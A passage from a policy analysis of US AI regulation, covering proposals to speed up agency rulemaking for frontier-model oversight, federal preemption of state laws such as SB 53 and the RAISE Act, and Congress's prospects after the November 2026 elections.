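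An agency that wants to ask ten or more companies the same questions needs separate approval under the Paperwork Reduction Act. Mark and Scher estimate that approval takes up to 208 days, but the steps they list add up to 268 with the final 60-day review. The agency might have to repeat the process whenever it changes its questions, so a form written for one generation of models could easily reach companies during the next.

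They propose that Congress exempt the AI agency from all three procedures. Congress can do so explicitly or, for White House review, by setting a deadline too short to allow it. Agencies can already skip public comment for "good cause", such as an emergency, but courts read that exception narrowly and may strike down a rule that relies on it wrongly.

A full exemption from the slow procedure would go too far. The procedure also protects a rule from quick repeal, as the short life of the 2025 rule on AI chips showed. Outside comment catches mistakes, and an agency that licenses a handful of companies in private could easily come to depend on them for information. Mark and Scher, who favor restricting dangerous models, give more weight to the harm from delay than to these risks.

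A more limited exemption seems better. The agency could quickly change technical details, such as computing thresholds, test methods and the questions on a form, if it published each change and took comments afterwards. Each change could expire after a year unless the agency confirmed it through the normal process. The basic duties and penalties would stay in the statute. No AI regulator has tried this, so it is unclear whether a year would be long enough, or whether the agency would keep renewing temporary rules.

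### Will Congress act?

Congress has had several chances to pass a national AI law. The Congressional Research Service mentions a 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act, that would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment. It also describes a 2026 discussion draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which would outline rules on transparency and assessment and provide for security testing of frontier models. Lawmakers circulate a discussion draft for comment before they introduce a bill, so its content can change a great deal.

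Much of the fight has been over whether a federal law should override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That November, 36 state attorneys general opposed another attempt in the annual defense bill (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up*, 2025), and Congress left the provision out. Trump then signed his December 2025 order against state AI laws, but the order can't repeal them.

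A federal override is the most serious threat to the durability of SB 53 and the RAISE Act. It could replace them with a stronger national law or remove them without a replacement. To avoid duplication without an override, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services accept a federal law or guidance document in place of the state's incident reporting if the federal standards are at least substantially equivalent.

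The November 2026 elections improved the chances of legislation but didn't remove the main obstacles. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats won at least 256 of 435 House seats and 55 of 100 Senate seats. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda and predicts a "dramatic uptick" in state and federal legislation. But most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans. They would also need either Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto, and they are well short of two-thirds.

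A compromise is possible, since the accord that Trump signed with AI companies in September suggested that its commitments might be worth turning into law. The most likely bargain is probably a national testing and reporting requirement in return for some limit on state laws. But many Democrats would resist giving up the state laws, and the administration has so far preferred voluntary schemes. Holding hearings is much easier than passing a statute, so the new Congress may investigate AI companies for two years without regulating them.

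Mark and Scher point out that governments have often acted on a new danger only after a disaster. The United States created its aviation safety agency in response to a 1956 midair collision over the Grand Canyon, and passed the Dodd-Frank Act after unemployment peaked at 10% in the financial crisis. The Hugging Face attack was a similar warning, but it may have done too little damage to move Congress to act.
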